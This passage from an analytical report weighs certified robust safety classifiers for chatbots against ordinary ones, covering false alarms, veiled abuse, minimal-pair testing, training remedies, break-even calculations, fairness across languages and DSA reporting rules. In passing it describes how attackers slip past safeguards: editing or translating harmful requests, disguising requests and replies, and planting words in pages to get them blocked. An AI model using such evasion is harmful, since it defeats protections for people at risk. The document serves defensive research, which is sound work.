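"How do I report a death threat?" differs by one word from "How do I write a death threat?" Victims often use the same vocabulary as the people who hurt them, so the classifier errors that affect them are also mainly false alarms. *Risk and Refusal* (2026) notes that people who disclose suicidal thoughts are typically expressing distress, not asking for harmful help. Refusing to engage may therefore turn away someone who is looking for support.

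In *Lost in Moderation*, Hartmann, Oueslati and colleagues (2025) tested five commercial moderation services in 2024 and examined a sample of 928 false alarms. Replies that challenged hate speech made up 6% to 9% of each service's false alarms, slurs that members of a group had reclaimed made up to 10%, and neutral sentences that merely named a group made up 6% to 27%. These shares don't measure how often the services flag such texts, because nobody counted the ones that passed. Moderation algorithms and human users both disproportionately flag posts in which people describe racism they have experienced, so training data based on user reports can contain the same mistake.

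Certified training might help this group if the classifier currently overreacts to single words. When Hartmann and colleagues replaced the names of dominant groups in sentences with those of marginalized ones, hate speech scores mostly rose. The word "gay" raised them by an average of 0.24 on a scale from 0 to 1. A one-word certificate on a harmless sentence would guarantee that no such replacement makes the classifier flag it.

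Pronouns can have a similar effect. *"You" Is Not Toxic* (2026) examines language models used to label comments for research. Rewriting harmless forum comments in the third person made one model, Anthropic's Haiku, flag them 3.7 to 8.1 percentage points less often. Rewriting a whole comment can take more edits than a certificate covers, but training for stability might still reduce this bias.

### Targets of veiled abuse

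When a classifier misses veiled abuse, the people targeted by it suffer. ToxiGen, the dataset that Kezins and colleagues used, consists largely of machine-written statements that demean a group without slurs or swearing. The table shows how often four of the services that Hartmann and colleagues tested made errors on ToxiGen and on Civil Comments, where the abuse is mostly explicit.

| Service | Missed, ToxiGen | False alarms, ToxiGen | Missed, Civil Comments | False alarms, Civil Comments |
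|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon Comprehend | 51.9% | 7.2% | 8.1% | 7.5% |
| Google Natural Language | 35.5% | 39.1% | 1.8% | 58.4% |
| Microsoft Azure Content Moderator | 63.9% | 16.4% | 28.1% | 20.4% |
| Perspective | 75.4% | 1.2% | 20.9% | 3.3% |

Amazon's row is the most informative because its false-alarm rate barely changed, while its miss rate rose from about one in twelve to more than half. Perspective missed even more of ToxiGen but was slightly better than Amazon at ranking hateful texts above harmless ones, so a lower threshold would recover some of its misses. These services have probably changed since 2024. Ordinary classifiers can also detect subtle abuse, as Kezins and colleagues' Llama-based classifier did on ToxiGen.

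Word deletion looks especially risky for this group. A comment may be abusive only because it combines a group's name with one verb. At a 90% deletion rate, both words remain in just 1% of copies. For both to remain in most copies, the deletion rate would have to be below 29%, and at rates that low even a unanimous vote can't certify a single edit.

A base classifier trained on such fragments might learn to flag any mention of the group's name. That would catch more abuse but also flag people who mention their own identity. Certified training could shift errors from the targets of abuse to people describing harm done to them, who are often members of the same groups. Nobody has tested this, so an operator should measure both missed abuse and false flags.

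### A test built from minimal pairs

A minimal pair is two texts that differ as little as possible but have opposite correct labels. *Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets* (Gardner, Basmova and colleagues, 2020) describes tests in which experts made small changes to existing examples, usually so that the right answer changed. A model gets credit only if it labels the original example and every altered version correctly. On film reviews, BERT's accuracy was 93.8% on the original test and 84.2% on the altered reviews, but it labelled both reviews correctly in only 77.8% of pairs. People scored about 94% on both the original and the altered reviews, so the altered ones weren't simply harder.

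People writing test pairs for a safety classifier should know its policy well and start from real requests. Most of Gardner and colleagues' examples took one to three minutes each. At that rate, a thousand would take 17 to 50 hours. Gardner and colleagues advise against checking a model's answers while writing, because that would focus the test on that model's weaknesses. Reviewers who don't know which text was altered should label both, and the operator should drop pairs on which they disagree.

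HaloGuard's developers built 155,769 harmless twins for their training data, each of which keeps the topic and alarming vocabulary of a harmful prompt but changes its purpose. The same recipe could supply test pairs, though a twin may differ from its original by many words. Test writers should also vary how they express the harmless purpose. If every twin includes "for a school report", a classifier can pass the test by recognizing the phrase, and an attacker can then get past the classifier by adding it to a harmful prompt.

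Each pair has four possible results. Here are invented figures for 400 pairs, with thresholds that give both classifiers the same false-alarm rate on ordinary traffic.

| Result | Control | Certified classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Both right | 320 | 270 |
| Both flagged | 40 | 45 |
| Both passed | 35 | 80 |
| Both wrong | 5 | 5 |

The share of pairs in which the classifier judges both texts correctly falls from 80% to 67.5%. In most of the new failures it passes both texts, so most of the loss falls on the people harmed by such requests. If it had flagged both texts more often instead, the loss would fall on people asking innocent questions. A classifier that flags everything gets half the individual texts right but scores zero on pairs. The operator should report results separately for look-alikes, accounts of harm and veiled abuse, since a gain for one group can hide a loss for another.

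Each set could include a third text that rewords the original without changing its meaning, such as by using a synonym, adding a typo or changing "you" to "they". This would show what the certified classifier does better. If it keeps its label on more of these rewordings but gets fewer pairs right, the operator can compare the gain with the loss.

The operator should also record how many word edits separate the two members of each pair. Both members can have correct one-word certificates only if they are at least three edits apart. If 140 of the 400 pairs are that far apart, no classifier can correctly certify both members of more than 35% of the pairs at one word, however it is trained.

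Gardner and colleagues caution that such a test can reveal mistakes but can't show that a classifier is right about every similar text, because nobody can write them all out. A high score on pairs is therefore evidence of accuracy only for the kinds of change the test's writers thought of.

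## Reducing the loss or choosing where it falls

Once tests show which errors certified training has added, a developer can try to remove them or shift them onto people who can bear them more easily. The cheapest remedies change what the certificate covers or how the training loss weighs mistakes. Collecting data and running a second classifier cost more. The studies below tested these remedies on malware, skin lesions, spam accounts and photographs. None tested a certified safety classifier, so applying their results to one is an inference.

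### Certifying only the harmful side

People attack a safety classifier mainly to get harmful text passed. A developer can therefore require wide margins on harmful training texts and only a correct label on harmless ones. In the earlier example of nine harmless prompts with one harmful prompt 0.15 away, mislabeling the harmful prompt gave the lowest training loss when both sides needed margins. If only the harmful prompt needs a margin, the network can place its boundary right beside the harmless prompts. It then labels all ten correctly, and the harmful prompt gets a certified radius of almost 0.15.

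With nine harmful prompts and one harmless one, the same rule instead hurts the person who sent the harmless prompt. If the network labels that prompt correctly, each harmful prompt falls at least 0.071 short of the required margin of 0.283, for a total penalty of 0.64. Flagging the harmless prompt reduces the penalty to 0.07. One-sided training therefore shifts the loss towards people whose innocent questions resemble many harmful ones.

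Pfrommer, Anderson and colleagues (2023), in *Asymmetric Certified Robustness via Feature-Convex Neural Networks*, designed a classifier for one-sided certificates. It passes the input through a simple feature map with a known Lipschitz constant, then through a convex function, and flags the input if the resulting score is above zero. The graph of a convex function never dips below any of its tangents, so the slope at one point limits how quickly the score can fall in every direction:

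certified radius = score / (Lipschitz constant of the feature map × slope of the score at that point)

For example, the score z² − 1 flags any z above 1 or below −1. At z = 3 the score is 8 and the slope is 6, so the certified radius is 8/6, or about 1.33. The boundary is 2 away, so the certificate is valid but conservative. The formula fails on the harmless side, because at z = 0.9 it gives a radius of 0.106 when the boundary is only 0.1 away.

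The paper opens with spam filtering, but its experiments cover one family of malware and three pairs of similar images. On the malware, the classifier's clean accuracy was 97.9%, compared with 97.7% to 98.6% for the other certified methods. Its certificates covered about a hundred times as many changed bytes as those from randomized smoothing, and each took 3 milliseconds to compute instead of nearly two minutes. Pfrommer and colleagues caution that reordering unrelated instructions in a file can change far more bytes than any certificate covers.

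Certifying only one side did not improve accuracy on harder images. The one-sided classifier scored 68.0% at telling cats from dogs, while a Lipschitz network that certifies both sides scored 76.1%. The one-sided classifier has to be convex, which is itself a severe constraint. The study includes no uncertified control, so it doesn't show how much accuracy either design loses.

Using this design on text requires a feature map with a known Lipschitz constant. A standard transformer can't provide one, but averaging a prompt's token embeddings would. A convex network on top of that average would be a more flexible version of the logistic regression that matched Thapliyal's jailbreak detector, and certifying harmful prompts would still take little compute.

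#### Scores that extra text can't lower

If attackers only add material, a developer can build a classifier whose harm score never falls when a text gains words. Pfrommer and colleagues describe such designs for malware detection. They also describe the corresponding attack on spam filters, in which spammers pad a message with innocent words. Unlike erase-and-check's guarantee, this one holds however much text is added. But the score also can't fall when added words show that a prompt is harmless. If "kill" alone raises an alarm, adding "a stuck Python process" can't cancel it, so programmers would get more false alarms.

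*Learning Security Classifiers with Verified Global Robustness Properties* (2021) reports both kinds of error for a related method. A detector of Twitter spam accounts, trained to satisfy five verified properties, had 5.4% lower recall and a 0.1% higher false-alarm rate than an ordinary model, so most of the loss fell on people who receive spam.

Lowering the threshold inflates the radii of one-sided certificates, so the developer should compare radii only at equal false-alarm rates. Some attackers also want harmless text flagged, and a certificate that covers only harmful text doesn't protect against them. Anthropic's classifiers check files and search results, so someone could try to get a web page blocked by planting a few alarming words in it.

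### Charging more for costly mistakes

A cost matrix assigns a weight to each kind of mistake, for example 10 for passing a harmful text and 1 for flagging a harmless one. *Provably Cost-Sensitive Adversarial Defense via Randomized Smoothing* (Xin, Chen and colleagues, 2025) uses a cost matrix in both certification and training.

Their certificate rules out only the changes of label that matter. Suppose a smoothed classifier has separate labels for different harms, and with σ = 0.5 the vote on a request is 50% fraud, 45% blackmail and 5% harmless. The ordinary radius is only 0.03, because a tiny change to the input could give blackmail the most votes. If the only mistake that matters is labelling the request harmless, the certificate compares 50% with 5%, and the radius is 0.41. Merging the two harms into one label before the vote raises the radius to 0.82, because that label gets 95% of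 the vote. Most safety classifiers have only two labels, so they gain nothing from the new certificate, and the useful part of the work is the training.

The training loss adds a penalty for each example whose certified radius is below a target. Examples from sensitive classes get their own target, and their penalty is multiplied by a weight for how serious the mistake is. Xin and colleagues tested this on photographs of skin lesions, weighting a missed malignant lesion ten times as heavily as a false alarm. The table gives the results at σ = 0.5. The false-alarm rates are calculated from the published accuracy, precision and recall, which imply that about 17% of the lesions were malignant.

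| Training | Accuracy | Recall, malignant | False-alarm rate | Malignant, correct and certified at 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noisy images only | 82.9% | 15.0% | 3% | 11.8% |
| Noisy images, malignant ones weighted more | 80.5% | 20.0% | 7% | 19.7% |
| Larger radii for all classes | 82.7% | 25.0% | 5% | 21.1% |
| Cost-sensitive radii | 83.2% | 41.3% | 8% | 34.4% |

Accuracy barely changes between the first row and the last because, per thousand lesions, the cost-sensitive classifier finds about 45 more cancers but also raises about 41 more false alarms. Accuracy is a poor guide here anyway, since calling every lesion benign would be about 83% accurate.

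The study doesn't compare the methods at equal false-alarm rates, so part of the gain in recall may come from a shifted threshold. The threshold still looks too high for the stated penalties of 10 for each miss and 1 for each false alarm. The best classifier's penalties total about 1,080 per thousand lesions, while flagging every lesion would total about 830. Xin and colleagues report a recall of 39.3% and a precision of 3.4% for an unsmoothed classifier. These figures can't serve as a control, because on a test set with 17% malignant lesions, any classifier with that recall would have a precision of at least 7%.

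On CIFAR-10, giving one weak class more weight raised its certified accuracy at a radius of 0.5 from 22.3% to 50.6% and lowered overall accuracy from 65.4% to 64.2%. The more elaborate loss reached 54.8% for that class and 67.5% overall. On larger photographs, reweighting lowered overall accuracy by almost six points. A developer can try reweighting in an afternoon, but should check the other classes as well as the average.

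A higher penalty for misses would make a safety classifier flag more harmless text, so the loss would fall on people asking innocent questions. Giving false alarms the higher penalty instead would shift the loss to people harmed by the text the classifier then let through.

### Different weights and radii for different classes

Applying the same penalty to every miss gives a rare harm no extra protection. Xu and colleagues, who found that adversarial training reduced accuracy far more on cats than on cars, also proposed a method that treats each class separately. It starts from a robust network and measures each class's error on held-out images. It then gives more weight to any class whose error exceeds the average by more than a set tolerance, trains further, and repeats. Another version gives the weak class a larger training radius instead. The table gives error rates on CIFAR-10 with a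 tolerance of five points.

| Training | Average, unaltered | Worst class, unaltered | Average, under attack | Worst class, under attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training | 15.5% | 33.8% | 56.4% | 82.7% |
| Older reweighting method | 19.2% | 28.3% | 58.2% | 80.1% |
| Class weights | 16.0% | 22.5% | 57.6% | 73.3% |
| Class radii | 16.9% | 24.9% | 51.9% | 75.5% |
| Weights and radii | 17.0% | 26.8% | 52.7% | 69.5% |

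Class weights cut the worst class's error by 11.3 points and raised the average error by only half a point, but they shifted error to the other nine classes. Together, those classes must have gained at least 16 points of error, or about 1.8 each, for the average to rise that much. The older method raised the average by 3.7 points and helped the worst class less, so the increase in average error depends heavily on how the developer reweights the classes. On house numbers, class weights reduced the worst class's error from 19.8% to 13.3% and also lowered the average.

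Weights and radii have different effects. When Xu and colleagues gave more weight to the part of the loss that measures whether an attack can flip a deer image, fewer images flipped, but the network mislabelled more unaltered deer. Enlarging the radius for deer made the network more robust on deer images without increasing those errors.

These networks have no certificates, and the idea carries over to some certified methods better than others. In Lipschitz training, the developer can set a larger radius for one class by requiring a larger margin on its training texts, because their labels are known. In smoothing, the operator must choose a noise level for each new request before knowing its label, and so can't assign more noise to one class. More noise would also tend to shrink a small harm category instead of protecting it.

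Some losses for Lipschitz networks already reallocate margin between individual examples. Brau and colleagues describe how BRONet's loss stops rewarding extra margin on examples that comfortably exceed the target, which frees capacity for the rest. However, that capacity goes to the bulk of the data, which may not include a category with 50 examples.

A safety classifier's harm categories share one label, so giving stalking requests more weight would mostly lower accuracy on harmless requests that resemble stalking. It wouldn't lower accuracy on fraud in the way that improving accuracy on cats lowers it on dogs. Multiplying the weight of 50 examples by twenty also adds no new examples, and the network may memorize the 50 it has.

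### More data

Reweighting redistributes the accuracy loss, but more training data can shrink it. Prach and Lampert (2024), in *Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification*, trained Lipschitz networks on subsets of CIFAR-10, with more passes over the smaller subsets to keep total computation equal. Each doubling of the training set added about five percentage points of certified accuracy at a radius of 36/255. At that rate, ten times as much data would add about 17 points. More computation on the same data helped much less.

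Prach and Lampert also ruled out some other explanations for the shortfall. Their Lipschitz networks could fit the training images almost perfectly, even with certificates at a radius of 1, so they weren't too small for the data. One architecture reached a clean accuracy of 93.2% when trained for accuracy and a certified accuracy of 61.7% when trained for certificates, so the constraint on each layer didn't by itself make it inaccurate. The networks failed to stay robust on new images.

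#### Why robustness needs more examples

A constructed task shows how much extra data a robust classifier can need. Each input has sixteen large features, each +1 or −1, and one tiny feature whose sign always matches the label. The sixteen large features also determine the label, but only through an arbitrary table of 65,536 entries. An ordinary classifier uses the tiny feature and is always right. An attacker can erase that feature, so a robust classifier has to learn the table. A thousand examples cover at most 1.5% of the entries, and the classifier can only guess the rest. Its accuracy under attack is therefore about 51%, even though a classifier that had learned the whole table would always be right.

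Photographs have some of the same structure. Prach and Lampert removed the 512 directions in which CIFAR-10 images vary most, leaving about 2% of the variation. An ordinary network could still use what remained to label about 85% of the test images correctly, but the remaining differences between images are too small for a robust network to use. The counterpart in text might be slight shifts in an embedding that reveal a speaker's intent. If so, subtle requests would need the most extra data.

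#### Generated examples

Image models can easily supply extra training examples. Generated images improved Hu and colleagues' network on CIFAR-10 and improved it slightly more on CIFAR-100, a similar collection with 100 classes. On CIFAR-100, clean accuracy rose from 57.4% to 62.1%, and certified accuracy at 36/255 rose from 44.1% to 51.2%.

More data and computing bring diminishing returns. Brau and colleagues cite an adversarially trained network that used 300 million generated images to reach 74% accuracy under attack on CIFAR-10. The cited work projects that getting close to its ceiling of about 90% would take roughly a billion times as much computing.

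*A Recipe for Improved Certifiable Robustness* (2023) suggests that generated images help because they are easier to classify on average. A Lipschitz network uses much of its limited capacity to memorize outliers and examples near the boundary, and adding easy images makes those a smaller share of the training set. Training on generated images alone made performance worse. If text behaves similarly, adding a million easy harmful prompts could raise average certified accuracy while the network devotes less capacity to veiled abuse and the harmless prompts that resemble it. A developer should therefore generate these hard pairs as well as plain examples, and measure accuracy on each group separately.

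The logarithmic pattern is encouraging for small categories because, if it held within each category, going from 500 examples to 1,000 would help as much as going from 500,000 to a million. But it may not hold when data is very scarce. The CIFAR-100 curve was almost flat in that range, so the first few doublings of data for a neglected language could barely help.

Good examples are also hardest to generate where they are scarcest. Paraphrases of ten known requests add little variety, and a language model that writes poor Nyanja can't supply good examples in it. Automatic translation checks are also least reliable in such languages. Tasawong and colleagues' work on Southeast Asian languages shows that generation can succeed, but it covers ordinary classifiers and languages with far more text than most. In other cases, native speakers and specialists have to write or correct the examples, which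 costs the developer money and exposes the writers to harmful material.

### Combining a certified and an ordinary classifier

A developer can also leave the certified classifier's mistakes uncorrected and run an ordinary classifier beside it. If the system flags a request whenever either classifier flags it, the guarantee for harmful text still holds. For example, if the certified classifier flags a request and its certificate covers up to two edits to its words, it also flags every version within two edits. The system therefore flags those versions too, whatever the ordinary classifier does.

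If the system flags a request only when both classifiers do, the guarantee no longer holds. The certified classifier still flags every version of the request, but an attacker needs only one version that the ordinary classifier passes, and the ordinary classifier isn't guaranteed to flag them all.

The invented figures below assume 1,000 harmful and 100,000 harmless requests. Both classifiers flag the same 730 harmful requests. The ordinary classifier also flags 170 that the certified one misses, and the certified one flags 20 that the ordinary one misses. Each classifier flags 1,000 harmless requests, including 400 that both flag. Guaranteed recall is the share of harmful requests that the system flags and will provably still flag after two word edits.

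| System flags a request if | Recall | False-alarm rate | Guaranteed recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| the ordinary classifier does | 90% | 1.0% | none |
| the certified classifier does | 75% | 1.0% | 50% |
| either does | 92% | 1.6% | 50% |
| both do | 73% | 0.4% | none |

Flagging whenever either classifier does more than recovers the lost recall, but 600 more people get a false alarm than with one classifier. In the worst case, where the two never make the same false alarm, their false alarm rates add up to 2%. To bring the total back to 1%, the developer has to raise at least one threshold, which loses some of the recovered recall.

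One sensible way to divide the work is to give the certified classifier a high threshold, so that it flags only blunt requests and rarely raises a false alarm, and to leave subtle requests to the ordinary classifier. People targeted by veiled abuse would keep their current protection, but without any guarantee that it survives rewording. A one-sided classifier suits this arrangement because the pair has no use for certificates on harmless text. Even when the certified classifier reliably passes a request, the ordinary one can flag an altered version of it.

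Requiring both classifiers to flag a text before blocking it instead preserves certificates on harmless text, because the system passes anything that the certified classifier passes. An operator worried about posts being flagged for naming a minority group might accept weaker protection against attackers to get that guarantee.

Averaging the two scores is risky because an attacker can still manipulate the ordinary one. If the ordinary score runs from 0 to 1 and counts for half the average, an attacker who drives it from 1 to 0 lowers the average by 0.5. The guarantee therefore holds only for texts whose average would stay above the threshold throughout the perturbation set even if the ordinary score were zero.

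### Refusing or checking again

The system can send a flagged request to a slower check, such as a larger model or a human reviewer, instead of refusing it. People whose innocent requests are flagged then mostly face a delay.

However, the second check changes what the certificate guarantees. If the check can release a request, the system blocks only what both stages flag, so the certificate no longer guarantees that the request will be blocked. It guarantees only that no alteration within the certified radius lets the request skip the second check. This may be nearly as useful if the second check is a human reviewer, since a two-word edit that changes a network's output will seldom fool a person. A larger model used as the second check may share the first model's weaknesses.

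Cognetti and Krishnamachari's results with an ordinary classifier give some idea of the tradeoff. Checking the reply in doubtful cases more than halved the refusals of innocent prompts but more than doubled the share of harmful prompts that the system answered.

With two classifiers, the system could refuse a request when both flag it as harmful and run a second check when only one does. In the table's example, it would refuse 730 harmful and 400 harmless requests immediately and send 190 harmful and 1,200 harmless ones to the second check. If that check is right nine times in ten, the system blocks 90.1% of harmful requests and 0.52% of harmless ones. This matches the ordinary classifier's recall with about half its false alarms. However, 1,080 people with harmless requests wait for an answer they would otherwise get at once or not at all, and the operator pays for 1,390 extra checks.

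Anthropic sends most flagged requests to a less capable model, which avoids the queue. If nothing can send a request back to the stronger model, the certificate still guarantees that no small alteration will get a certified harmful request there. Someone whose innocent request is flagged gets a weaker answer instead of none. The weaker model needs its own safeguards, because the certificate doesn't limit what that model will say.

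## Weighing the costs before deployment

A certified safety classifier is worth deploying only if attackers alter harmful requests, in ways its certificates cover, often enough to offset the unaltered ones it misses. The decision depends on which classifier the operator would use instead. It also depends on how the operator weighs one group's losses against another's, because a certified classifier can reduce total harm while leaving speakers of one language less protected.

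### The classifier it would replace

The comparison should start from the best uncertified system the operator could run. The final design that Cunningham and colleagues describe sets a high standard. Its first stage is a probe, a linear classifier that uses the protected model's internal activity and so needs almost no extra computing. The probe sends about 5.5% of traffic to a second classifier, a fine-tuned small language model, and the system combines their two scores. The table compares this system with Anthropic's earlier designs.

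| System | Computing (earlier pair = 100) | Serious vulnerabilities per 1,000 attack queries | Production traffic flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier pair of classifiers | 100 | 0.0187 | 0.073% |
| One classifier judging request and reply together | 150 | 0.0089 | 0.038% |
| Cheap classifier, then a stronger one | 27.8 | 0.0088 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then a stronger classifier | 3.5 | 0.0051 | 0.050% |

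The last system's 0.05% flag rate comes from a month of real traffic in December 2025, which the system scored in the background. Cunningham and colleagues compare this with 0.38% for the first version. But in *Constitutional Classifiers*, 0.38% was the increase in refusals, about 19 in 5,000 conversations. The earlier pair in the table flagged only 0.073%, so most of the apparent improvement came either before the new design or from a different way of measuring. The attack result is also uncertain because it is based on one vulnerability in 198,000 queries. If the last system were as vulnerable as the earlier pair, it would still do at least this well about 15% of the time.

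Anthropic's system screens only for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. An operator that must also catch fraud, threats and self-harm should expect to flag more. Even so, Anthropic's system would be hard for a certified classifier to match. A certified classifier that raised the false-alarm rate by half a percentage point would add ten times as many flags as Anthropic's system raises in total. Huang and colleagues' smoothed classifiers also needed 1,000 copies of each text to choose a label.

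For other kinds of harm, the operator can test all the candidates on the same prompts. Artificial Analysis' *Benchmarking guardrail models for safety, refusal, and latency* is a usable template, though its partner, NVIDIA, makes some of the classifiers it tests. Each classifier labels 7,232 prompts from three public collections, including 5,083 that people typed into a public chatbot and the 450 in XSTest. The main score weights the three collections equally, so XSTest counts as much as the chatbot prompts. The benchmark also reports recall and the share of harmless prompts allowed, which are more useful for this decision.

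Artificial Analysis measured delay by sending 450 prompts one at a time. That could make a smoothed classifier seem faster than it would be in heavy use, because an idle processor can run many copies of one prompt at once. An operator should also measure how many requests each system can handle per second under a full load. The operator also needs to include altered versions of the harmful prompts, or the test will show the drawbacks of certified training but few of its benefits.

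### How many requests attackers must alter

Suppose an ordinary classifier catches 95% of plain harmful prompts but only 40% of altered ones, while a certified classifier catches 90% and 80%. The certified classifier loses 5 points on plain prompts and gains 40 on altered ones. It catches more harmful prompts overall once the altered share exceeds

loss on plain prompts / (loss on plain prompts + gain on altered prompts) = 5 / (5 + 40) ≈ 11%

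In a minority language, the ordinary classifier might catch 80% of unaltered harmful prompts and 40% of altered ones, while the certified classifier catches 60% and 50%. The certified classifier then catches more harmful prompts overall only if attackers alter more than 20 / (20 + 10), or about 67%, of them. If attackers alter a fifth of harmful prompts in both languages, the certified classifier catches more than the ordinary one in the majority language but fewer in the minority language.

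An operator who counts alterations among flagged prompts can underestimate the share of harmful prompts that are altered, because the ordinary classifier misses most altered ones. If the true share in the majority language is 20%, altered prompts make up only 9.5% of the harmful prompts it flags. An operator who relied on that figure would think the share was below 11% and wrongly reject the certified classifier. Dividing the counts of altered and unaltered prompts by the classifier's recall for each kind corrects the error.

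False alarms also change the calculation. Suppose the service receives a million requests a day, including 900 harmful ones in the majority language and 100 in the minority language. Attackers alter a fifth of the harmful requests in each language, and the certified classifier's false-alarm rate is half a percentage point higher.

| Per day | Ordinary | Certified |
|---|---|---|
| Missed, majority language | 144 | 108 |
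| Missed, minority language | 28 | 42 |
| Missed, total | 172 | 150 |
| Additional false alarms | | about 5,000 |

The certified classifier misses 22 fewer harmful requests but wrongly flags about 5,000 more harmless ones. These extra false alarms could affect nearly 5,000 people. The certified classifier reduces total harm only if one miss is at least as bad as about 227 false alarms. The next table shows the altered share at which it becomes the better choice across both languages, for different judgments about how bad a miss is.

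| One miss is as bad as | Break-even altered share |
|---|---|
| 1,000 false alarms | 16% |
| 100 false alarms | 26% |
| 10 false alarms | none |

At a ratio of ten to one, the certified classifier does more harm even if attackers alter every harmful prompt. A single ratio for all harms would be too crude, because missing a request for help with a nerve agent is far worse than missing an insult, and refusing someone who discloses abuse is worse than sending a biology student's question to a weaker model.

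The operator could remove the extra 5,000 false alarms by raising the certified classifier's threshold, but would then have to remeasure recall and recalculate the break-even share.

### Whose losses count for more

The expected-harm calculation gives every miss the same weight. John Harsanyi defended this kind of reasoning in 1955, arguing that someone with an equal chance of ending up in anyone's position should choose whatever gives the highest average welfare. Leaving false alarms aside, the certified classifier in the example is better by this rule because it misses 150 harmful requests instead of 172. The best-known objection, from John Rawls's *A Theory of Justice* (1971), is that adding up welfare across a society ignores the separateness of persons. The certified classifier protects 36 people in the majority language, but its 14 additional misses in the minority language harm other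 people, who get nothing in return.

Rawls held that inequalities in a society's basic institutions are acceptable only if they benefit the least advantaged. He did not intend this as a rule for small decisions, but machine-learning researchers use a similar idea. In *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* (2020), Sagawa, Koh and colleagues train networks to minimize the loss of the group with the highest loss. In the example, the minority language has the lower recall under both classifiers, and its recall falls from 72% with the ordinary classifier to 58% with the certified one. Protecting the worst-off group therefore means keeping the ordinary classifier.

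Harsanyi objected in 1975 that such a rule lets a trivial gain for the worst-off outweigh any loss to everyone else. If attackers altered 60% of harmful prompts, the ordinary classifier would miss 198 more requests a day in the majority language, but the rule would still favour it because it would miss two fewer in the minority language.

A compromise is to give the worse-off extra weight without giving them a veto. Derek Parfit set out this view in *Equality or Priority?* (1991), where a benefit matters more the worse off its recipient is. In the example, the ordinary classifier is better if a miss in the minority language counts more than 36/14, or about 2.6, times as much as one in the majority language. But nobody knows the right weight. An operator that counts minority-language misses double will choose the certified classifier, and one that counts them triple will choose the ordinary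 one. The operator should therefore publish its weight before it sees the test results, so that it can't pick a weight to get the answer it wants.

The operator could instead set a minimum recall for every language and harm category, and choose the classifier with the lowest expected harm among those that meet it. This resembles Harry Frankfurt's claim in *Equality as a Moral Ideal* (1987) that what matters morally is whether each person has enough. The certified classifier fails a minimum of 60% but meets one of 55%. Any such minimum is arbitrary, and it gives no extra weight to losses above it. With a minimum of 55%, the fall from 72% to 58% counts for no more than the same number of additional misses in English.

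None of these rules requires equal recall, because an operator could achieve it by making the classifier worse in English, which would help nobody. Mittelstadt, Wachter and Russell criticize fairness methods for this kind of levelling down in *The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning* (2023).

A floor combined with a limit on how far any group's recall may drop seems the most practical choice, since outsiders can check both. It also gives the operator a reason to look for a third option. Here, using the certified classifier only in the majority language would reduce misses to 136 a day without lowering recall for either group. But attackers can translate their requests, and if half of those who alter requests in the majority language switched to the minority language, misses would rise to 172, the same as with the ordinary classifier alone. Weak protection in one language can therefore endanger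 people who don't speak it, so even an operator that cares only about the total has a reason to protect the worst-off group.

### When a certificate deserves weight

The example's assumption that the certified classifier catches 80% of altered prompts is plausible only if most alterations are like those it was trained to resist. Suppose instead that it catches 80% of prompts altered within its perturbation set but only 40% of the rest, the same as the ordinary classifier. The table gives the result for the majority language, leaving out false alarms.

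| Altered prompts inside the perturbation set | Certified recall on altered prompts | Break-even altered share |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 80% | 11% |
| 50% | 60% | 20% |
| 10% | 44% | 56% |
| 1% | 40.4% | 93% |

If the certified classifier also loses five points on alterations outside the set, and only 10% of alterations fall inside, it catches 39.5% of altered prompts. It is then worse on both plain and altered prompts, so there is no break-even share.

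None of the certification studies above measures what share of real attacks falls inside a perturbation set, but the share is probably small for a general chatbot. A certificate based on deleting 90% of words covers at most six word edits, and an attacker who pastes in a paragraph of role play makes far more. An operator can estimate the share by comparing each attack it has collected with the plain request behind it and counting the edits.

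Mangal and colleagues acknowledged in 2023 that real attackers need not respect such limits and that certified defences were not widely adopted. They still defend certificates because they consider resistance to small changes a minimum requirement for any model used where security matters. A classifier that fails after one misspelling is unlikely to withstand a determined attacker.

Small edits are also easy to automate, so blocking them forces attackers to do something harder, such as disguising requests more heavily, which can make the model's answers less useful to them. In Cunningham and colleagues' tests, Claude Opus 4 answered 74.2% of a set of difficult science questions correctly, but only 49% and 32.3% under two attacks that disguised the request and the reply. The gap between the two attacks suggests that a better disguise could preserve more of the model's ability.

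The case against deploying a certifiable classifier is that the operator loses accuracy on its traffic every day, while attackers can escape the guarantee by having any chatbot paraphrase their requests. The operator might get more protection for the same money by retraining an ordinary classifier against the attacks it sees.

One way to value the guarantee is as insurance against new attacks. Suppose an uncertified classifier catches 75% of prompts altered within the certified set under every known attack, but a new attack could cut this to 20%. A certified classifier is guaranteed to catch 50%. If q is the probability that someone finds the new attack, the uncertified classifier's expected recall is 75 − 55q percent, which is below the guaranteed 50% when q exceeds about 45%. The real threshold would be lower, because a certified classifier usually catches more than its guaranteed minimum.

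Mangal and colleagues also describe checking each input for a certificate as it arrives, and rejecting it or sending it to a reviewer if it has none. If the classifier passes a request and the certificate holds, no alteration within the radius can be the reason it passed. But if 30% of harmless requests lack certificates, a service with a million requests a day would send about 300,000 to reviewers. An attacker could lengthen the queue by submitting harmless requests designed to fail the check.

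For a general chatbot, a certificate therefore deserves little weight beyond the recall it adds on realistic altered prompts. It deserves more weight when an attacker's changes are limited, for example to adding a short comment to a page that someone else wrote.

### What the law makes operators disclose

Article 15 of the EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) requires online intermediaries, including social media platforms and search engines, to report the accuracy and error rate of their automated moderation. The article, reproduced in Prighter's *Due Diligence obligations for a transparent and safe online environment*, exempts micro and small enterprises unless they run a very large platform. Article 42(2), in Prighter's copy, also requires very large online platforms to break these figures down by each official EU language. This requirement does not apply to very large search engines, although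 several others in Article 42 do.

The distinction matters for chatbots because ChatGPT became a very large online search engine under the Digital Services Act on 31 August 2026, according to the European Commission's *Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act*. By January 2027 OpenAI must meet additional duties, such as assessing and reducing risks to minors and to fundamental rights. As Article 42 is worded, these duties don't include reporting accuracy by language.

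It is also unclear how far the duties apply to the chatbot itself. Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026) explain in *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU* that the designation is based on ChatGPT's search function, which has 159.1 million users in the EU. The Commission may or may not eventually designate the chat function in its own right. They see a case for treating the chat function as a "related system" that OpenAI's risk assessment has to cover. If they are right, the assessment could include a safety classifier that works badly in Maltese, even though OpenAI does not have to provide a table of accuracy by language.

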